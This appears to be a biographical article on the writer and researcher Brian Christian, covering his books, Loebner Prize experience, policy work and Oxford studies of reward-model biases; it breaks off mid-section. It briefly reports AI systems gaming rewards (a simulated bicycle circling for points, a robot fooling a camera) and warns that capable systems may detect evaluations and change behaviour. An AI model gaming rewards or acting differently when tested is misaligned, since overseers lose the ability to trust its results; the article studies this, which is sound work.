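# Brian Christian: poet, science writer and AI alignment researcher

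## Studies, poetry and The Most Human Human, to 2011

Brian Christian (born 1984) is an American writer and researcher who works on AI alignment and computational models of human thinking. He wrote *The Most Human Human* (2011), *Algorithms to Live By* (2016, with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths) and *The Alignment Problem* (2020). In 2026 he finished a doctorate at Oxford and became a Research Fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the *Research* page of his website.

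AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want and value. Much of it now concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and so can write and converse. Predicting text well does not guarantee answers that people like, so developers usually train the model further. They ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how much people would like it. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christian's first book is about the chatbots of his student years, which worked quite differently.

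### Brown, Seattle and the first research

Christian wrote and programmed from early on. In high school he once handed in a song instead of a book report, and at graduation the school named him its poet laureate, according to Sudermann (2025) in *Thinking outside the bot*, a profile for the University of Washington's magazine. According to the *Bio / Contact* page of his website, he also built websites for startups and very large companies in the 1990s and 2000s, which means he began as a teenager. At Brown University he could not decide whether he was a writer who loved science or the reverse, and he double-majored in computer science and philosophy.

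He then moved to Seattle for a master's degree in creative writing at the University of Washington, which he completed in 2008. The same year he won an award from the Academy of American Poets, and in 2010 the director Michael Langan turned his poem "Heliotropes" into a short film. Sudermann reports that in a class with the poet Linda Bierds, Christian started a prose poem about how a manufactured thing can teach people about reality. The poem grew into an essay that became part of his thesis, and the thesis became the foundation of his first book, *The Most Human Human*.

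By then he had published in psychology. At Brown he had met Griffiths, and the two worked with Michael Kalish of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette on an old problem about learning. Someone who sees two members of an unfamiliar category has to guess what else belongs to it, and many guesses fit equally well. The learner's earlier assumptions determine which guess they choose. Probability theory represents those assumptions as a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner has seen any data. People cannot report their priors directly, so psychologists had inferred them, for instance from which categories people find easiest to learn.

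Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) tried a more direct method in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*. A learner sees some examples and picks a hypothesis. The experimenters draw new examples from that hypothesis, show them to the next learner, and repeat the process to form a chain. Bayesian learners weigh each hypothesis h by P(d|h) × P(h), the probability of the data d under that hypothesis times its prior probability. Griffiths and Kalish had proved in 2005 that, under fairly general conditions, a chain of such learners converges to their shared prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

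If the hypotheses at some point in the chain already occur with the frequencies given by the prior, then the examples drawn from them occur with their overall probability P(d). Learners who respond to those examples will pick h with frequency Σ P(h|d)P(d), summed over all possible data. That sum equals P(h), so the learners' hypotheses also follow the prior. The influence of any other starting point fades, because each round passes on only a few examples and the next learner fills the gaps with assumptions. The argument requires people to choose hypotheses in proportion to their probability, and in general it fails for learners who always choose the most likely one.

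The team used drawings of amoebae to test whether people behave like this, which was still an open question. Each amoeba had a nucleus that was round or square, black or white, and large or small, which gave eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any four of the eight, so there were seventy possible species. Some species can be defined by one feature (all the round ones, say), while others need two or all three. Psychologists had known since 1961 that people learn one-feature categories most easily, so the team knew roughly what prior a working method should reveal. On each trial, a participant saw two members of a species and picked one of the fifteen sets of four that contained both. The computer drew the next pair from the chosen set, and each chain ran for ten rounds. To get long chains without hundreds of volunteers, the team had each participant act as their own successor.

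The chains settled within two or three rounds, whichever kind of species they had started from. One-feature species make up six of the seventy, yet had an estimated 69 per cent of the prior probability. In a second experiment participants saw three members of each species, which left only five sets to choose from. The chains changed more slowly, as the theory predicts when data leave less room for assumption, and had not settled by the tenth round. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with people's overall choices at 0.997 in the first experiment and 0.992 in the second.

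Those correlations somewhat overstate the support for the theory. Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from the same people's choices, though they did not fit it to the course of the chains. They also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment, whom their statistical analysis classed as probably answering at random. Unexpectedly, the kind of species that earlier studies had found hardest to learn was more popular, per set, than three supposedly easier kinds. The team's explanation was that earlier participants had to remember the examples, whereas theirs could see everything on screen and so could notice how symmetrical these species are.

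In 2007 Christian worked as a research assistant in the Computational Cognitive Science Lab at Berkeley. *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method for identifying inductive biases*, a journal article by the same three authors, followed in 2008 and is listed among the *publications* on Brian Christian's website. It extended the method to chains in which one person's answers became another person's examples. The University of Oxford's page *Brian Christian* lists only two key publications, the 2006 paper and a 2025 study of reward models.

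### The Loebner Prize

The book that made Christian's name, *The Most Human Human*, is about the Loebner Prize, a contest based on a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. To approach the question of whether machines can think, Turing suggested having a judge converse in writing with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and seeing whether the judge could tell which was which. The businessman Hugh Loebner founded and sponsored the prize, which staged a version of this test every year from 1991 to 2018.

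*Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011), a cover story for The Atlantic, described the rules of the 2009 contest. Each of four judges typed for five minutes with each member of a pair, a program and a human volunteer known as a "confederate", and then had ten minutes to decide which was the human. Judges also ranked all the contestants, partly to break ties. The program with the most votes and the highest ranking became the Most Human Computer and usually earned its makers $3,000, even if it had persuaded hardly any judges. The confederate whom the judges found most convincing became the Most Human Human.

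Turing had predicted that by 2000 a computer would fool 30 per cent of judges after five minutes, and many people around the contest treated this as the pass mark. In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three judges out of twelve, one vote short. Christian read the news and volunteered as a confederate for the following year. The organisers told him to just be himself. He thought this was poor advice, because the humans in the 2008 transcripts were so dull that judges had apologised to them for the conversation, and he spent months preparing instead.

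The contest took place in Brighton, England, on 6 September 2009. No program fooled any judge, so the rankings decided the prize, which went to the programmer David Levy, according to *David Levy Winner of 2009 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a post on Huma Shah's blog. One judge quoted in the post reported that nobody on the panel had trouble telling people from programs after the first or second turn. People changed the subject unpredictably, let the judge take over, coped with pronouns and half-sentences, and made typing errors that they then corrected. Christian won the title of Most Human Human, competing more with the other confederates than with the programs, since the judges spotted the programs so easily.

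### The argument of the book

Doubleday published *The Most Human Human* in March 2011. Its central observation is that the chatbots of the time did not hold conversations. They were "stateless", meaning that each reply took account of only the last remark. Christian explained the difference to The Paris Review using the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the questions could be shuffled and every answer would still be correct. A human conversation usually stops making sense if its lines are shuffled, because people rely on what they have already said to each other, sometimes years before.

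His best example is MGonz, a program written by Mark Humphrys. In the 1960s the chatbot ELIZA had imitated a therapist, using stock questions about the user's feelings to hide its lack of understanding. Humphrys kept the method but changed the character to an abusive bore, which when stuck would tell the user to "type something interesting or shut up". Christian pointed out in *Mind vs. Machine* that this works alarmingly well because a quarrel is stateless, meaning that each insult answers only the one before it. A person who has lost his temper no longer needs the context that would expose the machine. The journalist Charles Platt won the contest's human title in 1994 by behaving much like MGonz, being in his own words "moody, irritable, and obnoxious".

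Christian based his own tactics in Brighton on this diagnosis. He told The Paris Review that if asked about the morning's weather, he would have said it was grey and rainy, then added that he lived in Seattle, so he was used to it. The added detail connects the answer to his life and gives the judge something to ask about next. He also tried to finish the judges' sentences and answer questions before they were asked, because he thought much of the skill in conversation lies in its form, such as who holds the floor, when to interrupt, and how "um" differs in meaning from "uh". The book then argues that anyone who talks by rote is easy to imitate, so a test designed to measure machines also measures how well people converse.

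In a 2011 review in American Scientist, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected that the book's framing conflated Turing's thought experiment with the Loebner contest, which most AI researchers ignored. Turing's 30 per cent figure was a side remark; the test itself has no time limit, and a machine passes only if judges cannot statistically tell it from a person. Shieber also thought the "most human human" title meant little, because it goes to whoever is easiest to distinguish from that year's chatbots and their particular tricks. That seems right, since Christian worked out what the programs did badly and did those things well. But the objection applies more to the title and the contest than to the book's analysis of conversation, and Shieber himself thought the book was best when it moved furthest from the Brighton contest.

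Other reviewers were warmer. Science News found *The Most Human Human* "engaging and thought-provoking", and Kirkus Reviews called it a "heady exploration". The book became a Wall Street Journal bestseller, a New York Times Editors' Choice and one of The New Yorker's favourite books of the year.

### The argument after 2011

Statelessness is no longer a weakness of the leading systems, because a language model bases each message on the conversation so far. It can refer back to earlier messages and stay in character. The Loebner Prize dropped the Turing test format after 2018 and held its last contest, with no human competitors, in 2019. Nobody had won its two grand prizes, and the decisive result came from outside the competition.

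In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a randomised trial with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They picked ELIZA, included to check that they were paying attention, 23 per cent of the time. The trial used the criterion Shieber had insisted on, statistical indistinguishability, but kept the Loebner contest's time limit.

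These results support some of what Christian wrote. He had urged confederates to get away from small talk, which was the interrogators' most common approach but helped them little. Asking about the weather was among the least effective things they could do, while saying something strange to see how the witness reacted worked far better. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mostly cited style and the flow of the exchange and seldom mentioned knowledge or reasoning, which fits Christian's emphasis on form. Ignorance was also a good sign that a witness was human. Christian had told The Paris Review about a Shakespeare expert in an earlier contest whom two judges took for a computer because they thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare.

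His larger hope holds up less well. If manner distinguishes a person, it should be hard to fake, but Jones and Bergen showed that a page of instructions could supply it. Without the persona, interrogators judged the same GPT-4.5 to be human only 36 per cent of the time. The model could converse in both conditions, but the prompt added a personality, which is what Christian had offered the judges in Brighton.

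Christian had expected a machine to pass eventually, and thought the first defeat would be "a call to arms" that pushed people to talk to each other better. The trial shows little sign of this. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made interrogators consistently more accurate. The conditions gave the human side little help, though. A typical game lasted eight messages, and the human witnesses were ordinary participants who had not spent months studying how chatbots fail, as Christian had.

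## Algorithms to Live By and The Alignment Problem, 2012 to 2023

Christian wrote his next two books during a long association with Berkeley, where Griffiths ran the Computational Cognitive Science Lab. According to Christian's website, he was a visiting scholar at the Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences from 2012 to 2015, at the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS) in 2018–2019, and at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in 2020. In 2020 he became an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded.

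He also kept up technical work outside the university. In *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report that he became Director of Technology at the publisher McSweeney's in 2013, and that he contributed code to Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites.

### Algorithms to Live By

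*Algorithms to Live By*, which Christian and Griffiths published in April 2016, is about decisions that people make with too little time, memory or information, such as which flat to take, where to eat or what to do first. Computers have the same limits, so computer scientists have spent decades looking for good strategies and have proved that some are the best possible. Christian and Griffiths argue that people can use these strategies too. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that the mathematics sometimes gives explicit advice, while in other cases the parallel is looser and mainly helps people see what kind of problem they have.

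One piece of explicit advice in *Algorithms to Live By* applies when an employer interviews applicants in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The rule most likely to find the best applicant is to reject everyone in the first part of the search, a fraction x of a large pool, then hire the next applicant who is better than all the earlier ones. If the best applicant appears later, at fraction t, the rule finds them only if the strongest of the earlier applicants fell in the first part, which has probability x/t. Averaging over every position the best applicant could have gives a success rate of x ln(1/x). This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and the success rate is then also about 37 per cent.

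So someone who follows the best possible rule still fails almost two times in three. In *Why You Should Stop Agonizing Over Decisions, According to Computer Science*, a Next Big Idea Club interview with both authors, Christian said people should take some comfort from this, because a bad outcome does not mean they chose badly. But the figure depends heavily on the set-up. If a rejected applicant has an even chance of agreeing to come back, the employer should spend 61 per cent of the search looking.

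Christian also drew a wider conclusion about rationality, that many human shortcuts look sensible if the time and effort of thinking are counted as part of a decision, as computer scientists count them. He gave Wiblin and Harris the example of the Linux operating system, whose developers changed the scheduler, the component that decides which task the processor runs next, in about 2003. The new scheduler ranked tasks less accurately but more than made up for it by leaving more time to do them. While researching the book, Christian also came across a problem about choosing restaurants by the physicist Richard Feynman, and he returned to it years later.

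### Caching and human memory

The caching chapter of *Algorithms to Live By* is about deciding what to keep close at hand. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need soon, and fetching anything else takes far longer. Once the cache is full, every new item pushes out an old one, so the computer needs a rule for what to evict. The ideal rule, which the computer scientist László Belady described in 1966, is to evict whatever the computer will need furthest in the future. Nobody can know that in advance, but practical rules can be judged against the ideal. A simple one, "least recently used", evicts whatever has gone unused for longest. It works well because programs tend to return to data they have just used.

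Christian applied this to the piles of paper on his desk. He told Next Big Idea Club that someone who always puts the last paper they handled on top of the pile "can do no better".

He and Griffiths had already tested how far human memory resembles a cache in a 2014 paper with Avi Press and Michael Pacer, *Caching Algorithms and Rational Models of Memory*. They compared caching with a model that the psychologists Anderson and Schooler had proposed in 1991. In that model, each memory has a strength, which rises with every encounter and then fades, and people search their memories from the strongest down until the rest are too weak to be worth the effort. The model puts no limit on how many memories a person can hold. Press and colleagues asked what would follow if memory were finite, so that new items forced out old ones.

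They fed words from New York Times headlines of 1986 and 1987 one by one into simulated caches, each with its own eviction rule, and counted how often the next word was missing. As an eviction rule, Anderson and Schooler's model did only slightly better than random eviction. The two best practical rules were "least frequently used", which evicts the word with the fewest uses so far, and a hybrid that counts uses but gives old ones less weight. This was surprising because "least recently used" generally beats "least frequently used" on computer data. The team's explanation was that a few words make up much of the language and stay common whatever is in the news. But leaving out the ten most common English words barely changed the results, so the advantage cannot come from words like "the" alone.

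The team then looked for three familiar patterns of human memory. People remember something better if they have met it often (practice) or recently (recency). After a long delay, they also recall it better if their encounters with it were spread out rather than close together (spacing). All the caches showed practice and recency effects. Only Anderson and Schooler's model showed the spacing effect, and even Belady's rule, which uses perfect knowledge of the future, did not. Press and colleagues concluded that if human memory is well adapted to its surroundings, an unlimited store that takes effort to search may describe it better than a cache does.

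One set of headlines is not enough to settle that question, but it is relevant to the advice about paper. Putting the most recently used paper on top works well if people return to their papers the way programs return to data. In the one human environment the team tested, ranking items by how often they were used worked better than ranking them by how recently.

### The Alignment Problem

*Algorithms to Live By* also has a chapter on overfitting, which Griffiths described to Next Big Idea Club as concentrating on what we can measure and losing sight of what matters. In one of the chapter's examples, a police officer grabs a robber's gun and immediately hands it back, as he had done at the end of every practice run. Christian's third book, *The Alignment Problem*, is largely about machines that learn the wrong lesson in a similar way.

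Christian told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, his second interview for the podcast, that he began working full-time on *The Alignment Problem* in 2016. By then, as he put it, two authors had "pulled the fire alarm". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned about long-term risks to humanity, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* about the harm that algorithms already do. Christian wanted to describe what researchers were doing in response. He interviewed about 100 people, prepared a first draft in 2017 at MacDowell, an artists' residency, and delivered the manuscript in October 2019. Norton published the book a year later, in three parts called Prophecy, Agency and Normativity.

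Prophecy deals with systems that classify and predict. One of its main cases is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. A 2016 investigation by the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica led to wide criticism of the program for racial bias. But a fair prediction can mean several things. In *How Should a Society Be?*, Christian asked whether a fair program is one that wrongly flags the same share of people in each group or one that wrongly clears the same share.

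An invented example shows why this is hard. Take two groups of 100 defendants, of whom 50 reoffend in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose that in both groups the program flags 80 per cent of those who reoffend, and that 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Since 50 people in the first group and 80 in the second do not reoffend, the chance that such a person is wrongly flagged is 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. Even with more data, making those chances equal would require the designers to let the program catch a different share of reoffenders in each group, or to accept that a different share of the people it flags reoffend.

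Agency is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn it points. Christian's favourite example of how this goes wrong comes from Danish researchers who trained a program in the 1990s to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. A beginner would almost never get there by chance, so they also gave it points for making progress. The program learned to ride in circles as fast as it could. If each metre towards the goal earns a point and each metre away loses none, a circle ten metres across earns ten points a lap. The solution is to take away a point for every metre in the wrong direction, so that a full lap earns nothing. The reward then depends on where the bicycle is, regardless of how it got there. Griffiths made the same mistake when he praised his small daughter for sweeping up, and she tipped the rubbish back on to the floor to sweep it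 again.

Christian thinks such parallels are more than anecdotes, and the best evidence is the story about dopamine that he told Wiblin and Harris. In temporal difference learning, a program learns from changes in its own predictions, without waiting for the final result. If on Monday it predicts an 80 per cent chance of rain on Friday, and on Tuesday it predicts a 60 per cent chance, it can adjust on Tuesday. Neuroscientists had found that a monkey's dopamine neurons fired when it came upon a piece of fruit but stopped after a while, even though the monkey still wanted the fruit. Peter Dayan, who had worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised the pattern. The neurons were signalling that things had turned out better than the monkey predicted, so they stopped firing once it fully expected the fruit.

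In Normativity, Christian asked how machines could learn what people want, given that people are so bad at writing it down. One method he described is inverse reward design, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley. Designers choose a system's rewards with certain situations in mind, but many other rewards would have produced the same behaviour in those situations and different behaviour elsewhere. The system therefore treats the reward it received as evidence of what the designers wanted. It can go ahead when the possible interpretations of that reward call for the same behaviour, as they do in familiar conditions, but has a reason to be cautious or to ask when they conflict in a strange situation.

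A system that is unsure of its goals also has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wanting to do so suggests that it has made a mistake. But people can switch it off by accident. Christian's example is a driver who knocks the autopilot's off button with an elbow while reaching for a drink. It would be dangerous for the car to obey, but also dangerous for it to routinely assume that its driver didn't mean to press the button. To distinguish accidents from deliberate commands, designers need a good model of how people's behaviour differs from what they want, and Christian thought the existing models were rudimentary.

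### His views in 2021

When Christian began work on the book, he suspected that people working on unfair classifiers and people working on the long-term safety of AI were part of the same project, because both wanted machine learning systems to do what we want. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2021 that this applied equally to a six-parameter formula for parole recommendations and to a language model with 100 billion parameters. About half the people he interviewed for the book had disagreed. Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI by 2021, had agreed early on, and Christian named him as the person whose outlook was closest to his own. The book's order reflects Christian's view. He put present-day harms first so that readers would start from things that had happened and then imagine worse versions.

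His largest worry in that interview extended beyond AI. He feared that people would lose control to simplified models of the world that are powerful enough to make the world fit them. If a self-driving car has no concept of jaywalking, it will hit jaywalkers, people will stop jaywalking, and the car's model will have become correct. He saw climate change and inequality as alignment problems of this kind, in which societies maximised profit or GDP and damaged things that those measures left out. He was pessimistic about AI partly because these problems remained unsolved.

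He was less alarmed about AI itself than some. He expected progress to be gradual and to come from systems like those of the day, and he rejected the view, which he and Wiblin associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that capabilities might leap ahead suddenly. He still wanted the institute to have more money, given the stakes. He also expected "a long slog" through ordinary misalignment before deliberate deception became the main concern. At the time, he worried more about systems that produce whatever works, true or not. For example, OpenAI had trained a robot to move an object to a certain place, but the robot moved it to where it only looked right to the camera. He was also unsure whether companies would keep paying for safety research once they had products to sell.

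Christian drew hope mostly from the growth of the field. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2016, people who said they worked on safety got puzzled looks, but a year later there was a full-day workshop on it. Some experiments had also succeeded when they might well have failed. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and their colleagues had people look at pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choose the one more like a backflip. After about an hour, the robot could do backflips, though nobody had written down what a backflip is. The same idea underlies RLHF. Christian was also encouraged by progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks, but he thought this research was about five years behind the newest language models. On balance he was "more hopeful than not".

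### Reception and criticism

David Shaywitz called *The Alignment Problem* "nuanced and captivating" in The Wall Street Journal, and Virginia Dignum reviewed it favourably in Nature. In 2022 it won Christian an Eric and Wendy Schmidt Award for Excellence in Science Communication from the US National Academies. In January 2024 Stephen Marche put it first in a New York Times list of the five best books about AI.

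The most substantial objection came from Robert Wiblin in the same 2021 interview, though he admired the book. He doubted that climate change is an alignment problem in Christian's sense. He argued that people have long known that maximising profit damages the climate, and that the damage continues because some groups gain from it and the rest cannot coordinate to stop them. A better way of specifying goals would not change that. Similarly, the technical problem of aligning AI might be solved while the political problem remains. Christian called this "totally fair". He had planned a tenth chapter on how to serve many people who want different things, but the book was already about 18 months overdue. The chapter would not have reached a neat solution, because the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

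I think most readers would agree that Wiblin is right about the climate, but his objection doesn't undermine the book's technical cases. The bicycle program rode in circles even though no rivals or conflicting interests were involved.

Christian himself conceded other limits. He had not been keen to interview people who thought advanced AI was nothing to worry about, because he wanted to tell a story rather than stage a debate. Readers who doubt that advanced AI is a worry will therefore not find the best case for their view in the book. The book also concentrates on older language technology, which represented single words as lists of numbers. Christian said he would have written more about the newer language models if he were starting again.

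### Policy work

From 2023 to 2025 Christian belonged to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose other members included the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji. In June 2023 the group answered a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce. Its members came from different sectors and disciplines, but they agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention, a position Christian had found divisive in 2016.

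The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) asked the government to encourage or require developers to evaluate their systems before and after release, and to publish relevant results, including failures. The group wanted qualified outside researchers and auditors to have access to AI systems, and wanted that access to be mandatory for systems in high-stakes uses. Many companies' terms of use forbade audits, so the group urged the government to scrutinise such clauses and to consider legal protection for people who audit in good faith. It also recommended standard documentation, including "reward reports" recording what a system is optimising for and how that changes over time.

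The group acknowledged that evaluations could not yet give credible assurance in many settings. It warned that highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect what an evaluation was testing and change their behaviour accordingly. Two years earlier, Christian had thought such worries were a long way off.

The NTIA published its recommendations in March 2024. According to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024), the recommendations included labels describing a system's training data and limitations, and registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. The group had asked for similar documentation and suggested a central registry of audit reports, though the agency had consulted widely and may have got these ideas elsewhere. The Institute for Advanced Study lists two more papers by the group, one for the United Nations on global AI governance (September 2023) and one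 for the Commerce Department on open foundation models (March 2024).

In 2024, Christian co-wrote a paper with Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and others on "personhood credentials", a way for people to prove online that they are human without giving up their privacy.

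## The Oxford doctorate and its studies of reward models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, at the age of 39, Christian began a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford. He told the university that he had an existential crisis every time he finished a book, and that *The Alignment Problem* had left him with "a sense of unfinished business". He said that "what began as scholarly and journalistic questions simply turned into research questions", and that he wanted to take some of them further than a lay reader would care to go.

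Christian said in the full University of Oxford interview of April 2024 that he applied only to Oxford. He had got to know it while interviewing researchers for the book, and he made up his mind after having coffee with Christopher Summerfield in 2022. Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist whose group studies how people learn and make decisions, according to the University of Oxford's page *Christopher Summerfield*. He supervised the doctorate, with Jakob Foerster of the engineering department and the psychologist Tsvetomira Dumbalska as co-supervisors, and a Clarendon Scholarship paid for it. Christian finished in 2026 with a thesis called *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*. His college, Lincoln, gave him its thesis examination prize, according to his website.

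Christian's starting point was that most AI systems treat people as rational maximisers, although supermarkets put chocolate by the checkout because people are not. It seemed to him that computer scientists had written "a giant IOU" for a real model of human decision making. He also doubted the usual assumption that things simply have a reward value which people then pursue. Aesop's fox, for example, cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour, changing their value to suit what he can get.

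In their two main papers on reward models, Christian and his colleagues examined the models that developers already use as a substitute for human preferences. Besides Summerfield and Dumbalska, his co-authors on both were Hannah Rose Kirk of the Oxford Internet Institute and Jessica Thompson, a postdoctoral researcher in psychology.

### How a reward model learns

Developers build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, known as the base model, and training it on people's choices between pairs of answers, known as preference data. The usual method goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and converts the scores of two answers, rA and rB, into a probability:

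P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a three-point gap gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the choices people made. The correction to the gap is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a choice predicted at 95 per cent has a tenth of the effect of one predicted at 50 per cent.

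The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change its predictions. A raw score therefore means little by itself, and anyone comparing two reward models has to look at how they rank answers.

### Scoring every token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues made that comparison as complete as they could in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The team asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, a method called exhaustive token search. They took the idea loosely from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who had argued that since a common type of floating-point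 number has only four billion values, one may as well test a function on all of them.

They studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model of its small size. Developers had built all ten on either Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. Even two-token answers would have required scoring more than 16 billion combinations for the smaller vocabulary.

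Two of the models came from one developer, who had used the same preference data for both. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and abuse, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggested that the first pattern reflected training against harmful answers and the second reflected training for helpful ones. But because both models were trained on the same preference data, the difference more probably comes from the base models.

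The team then compared the models with people. On the website EloEverything, volunteers see two items from Wikipedia, which may be things, people or concepts, and choose which they rank higher. The team collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering about 7,500 items, and had the reward models score the same items. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two reward models, τ averaged 0.55, meaning they ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the volunteers, it averaged 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50.

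Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The volunteers' favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked 320th on average. Some of this gap between people and models may come from the task, because the volunteers saw pictures and were asked "which do you rank higher?", a vaguer question than the one the models got. The volunteers were also not a representative sample. These limitations do not explain why the models disagreed with each other.

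Differences between reward models matter because developers may treat highly ranked ones as interchangeable. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports that a Llama model behaved strikingly differently depending on which of three popular reward models was used to train it. One produced a language model that aimed at accuracy and a varied vocabulary, and left out explicit material without actively refusing requests. A high benchmark score is a poor guide to such differences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from a pool of 27 reward models and preference-trained language models.

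### Framing and word frequency

When the prompt was a request for the greatest or best thing, the scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. When it was a request for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though in only five of the ten models. People similarly tend to pick the holiday with more attractions when asked which of two to choose, and the one with more drawbacks when asked which to cancel, even if it is the same holiday.

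Changing "best" to "worst" in the question did not simply reverse the scores either. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, while evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. Christian and colleagues pointed out that raters usually say which answer is better and never which is worse. This may leave reward models least able to distinguish between bad answers, where that ability matters most for safety training. The conjecture is reasonable, but the team did not test it by training a reward model on the opposite question.

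Common words also scored higher than rare ones, significantly so in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". The paper compares this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have encountered often. A language model learns word frequencies in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, so the effect could come from the base model. After the analysis adjusted for positive words being more common in English, only two models still showed the effect for "best", but eight showed it for "worst". The "worst" results are therefore better evidence that the effect comes from the base model.

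### Words for groups of people

The most troubling scores were for words for groups of people. EloEverything's volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Individual models also gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for gay people and Jews.

Christian and colleagues think this is an unintended effect of safety training. Hateful answers often mention such groups, and raters reject those answers. If the data contain too few good answers that mention the same groups, a reward model can learn to penalize the word instead of the hostility. Hate-speech filters have made the same mistake with words like "Muslim" and "mosque".

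One detail supports this explanation. The team searched one Gemma-based model for the lowest-scoring short answers to questions about the greatest thing and the worst thing, and "Jews" was among them for both. If the model had learned to associate Jews with bad things, it should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both look more like a penalty for any mention of the group. The team could not test the explanation directly because developers document their training data poorly.

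A one-word answer is strange to judge, though, and later work has shown both that the worry is justified and that single tokens can mislead. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test with full responses in which only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt changed. The reward model scored the same response higher when the race given was white or the gender male. Elle, a co-author of Christian's second paper, had already reported in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes.

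Elle also worked on *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which reuses the "greatest thing ever" prompt to study dialect. Reward models gave higher scores to individual words found only in the African American English texts than to those found only in the matching standard English texts. This advantage did not hold when the models scored whole passages of reasoning, so the single-token scores alone would have been misleading. In those passages, dialect received penalties that varied with the task and the model.

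Christian's team also tried longer answers, using a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The method produced strings full of emoji and broken grammar, with themes similar to those of the one-word answers. However, the team ran it on only one reward model and did not formally test the framing effects or the match with human rankings on longer text. All the prompts were in English.

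The ten models are also small and date from 2024. Newer ones have faults too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench's second edition. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it came with an admission of doubt. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity reduced that bias but was much less effective against sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits. Christian later studied sycophancy in language models.

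### Agency and communion

The 2025 paper had suggested that reward models inherit quirks from their base models, but its evidence was weak. The choice of base model by itself explained about a quarter of the variation in how closely the rankings agreed. When the team controlled for the models' RewardBench rank, size and developer, the effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The team studied only ten models, and three of the four built on Gemma were far larger than any built on Llama.

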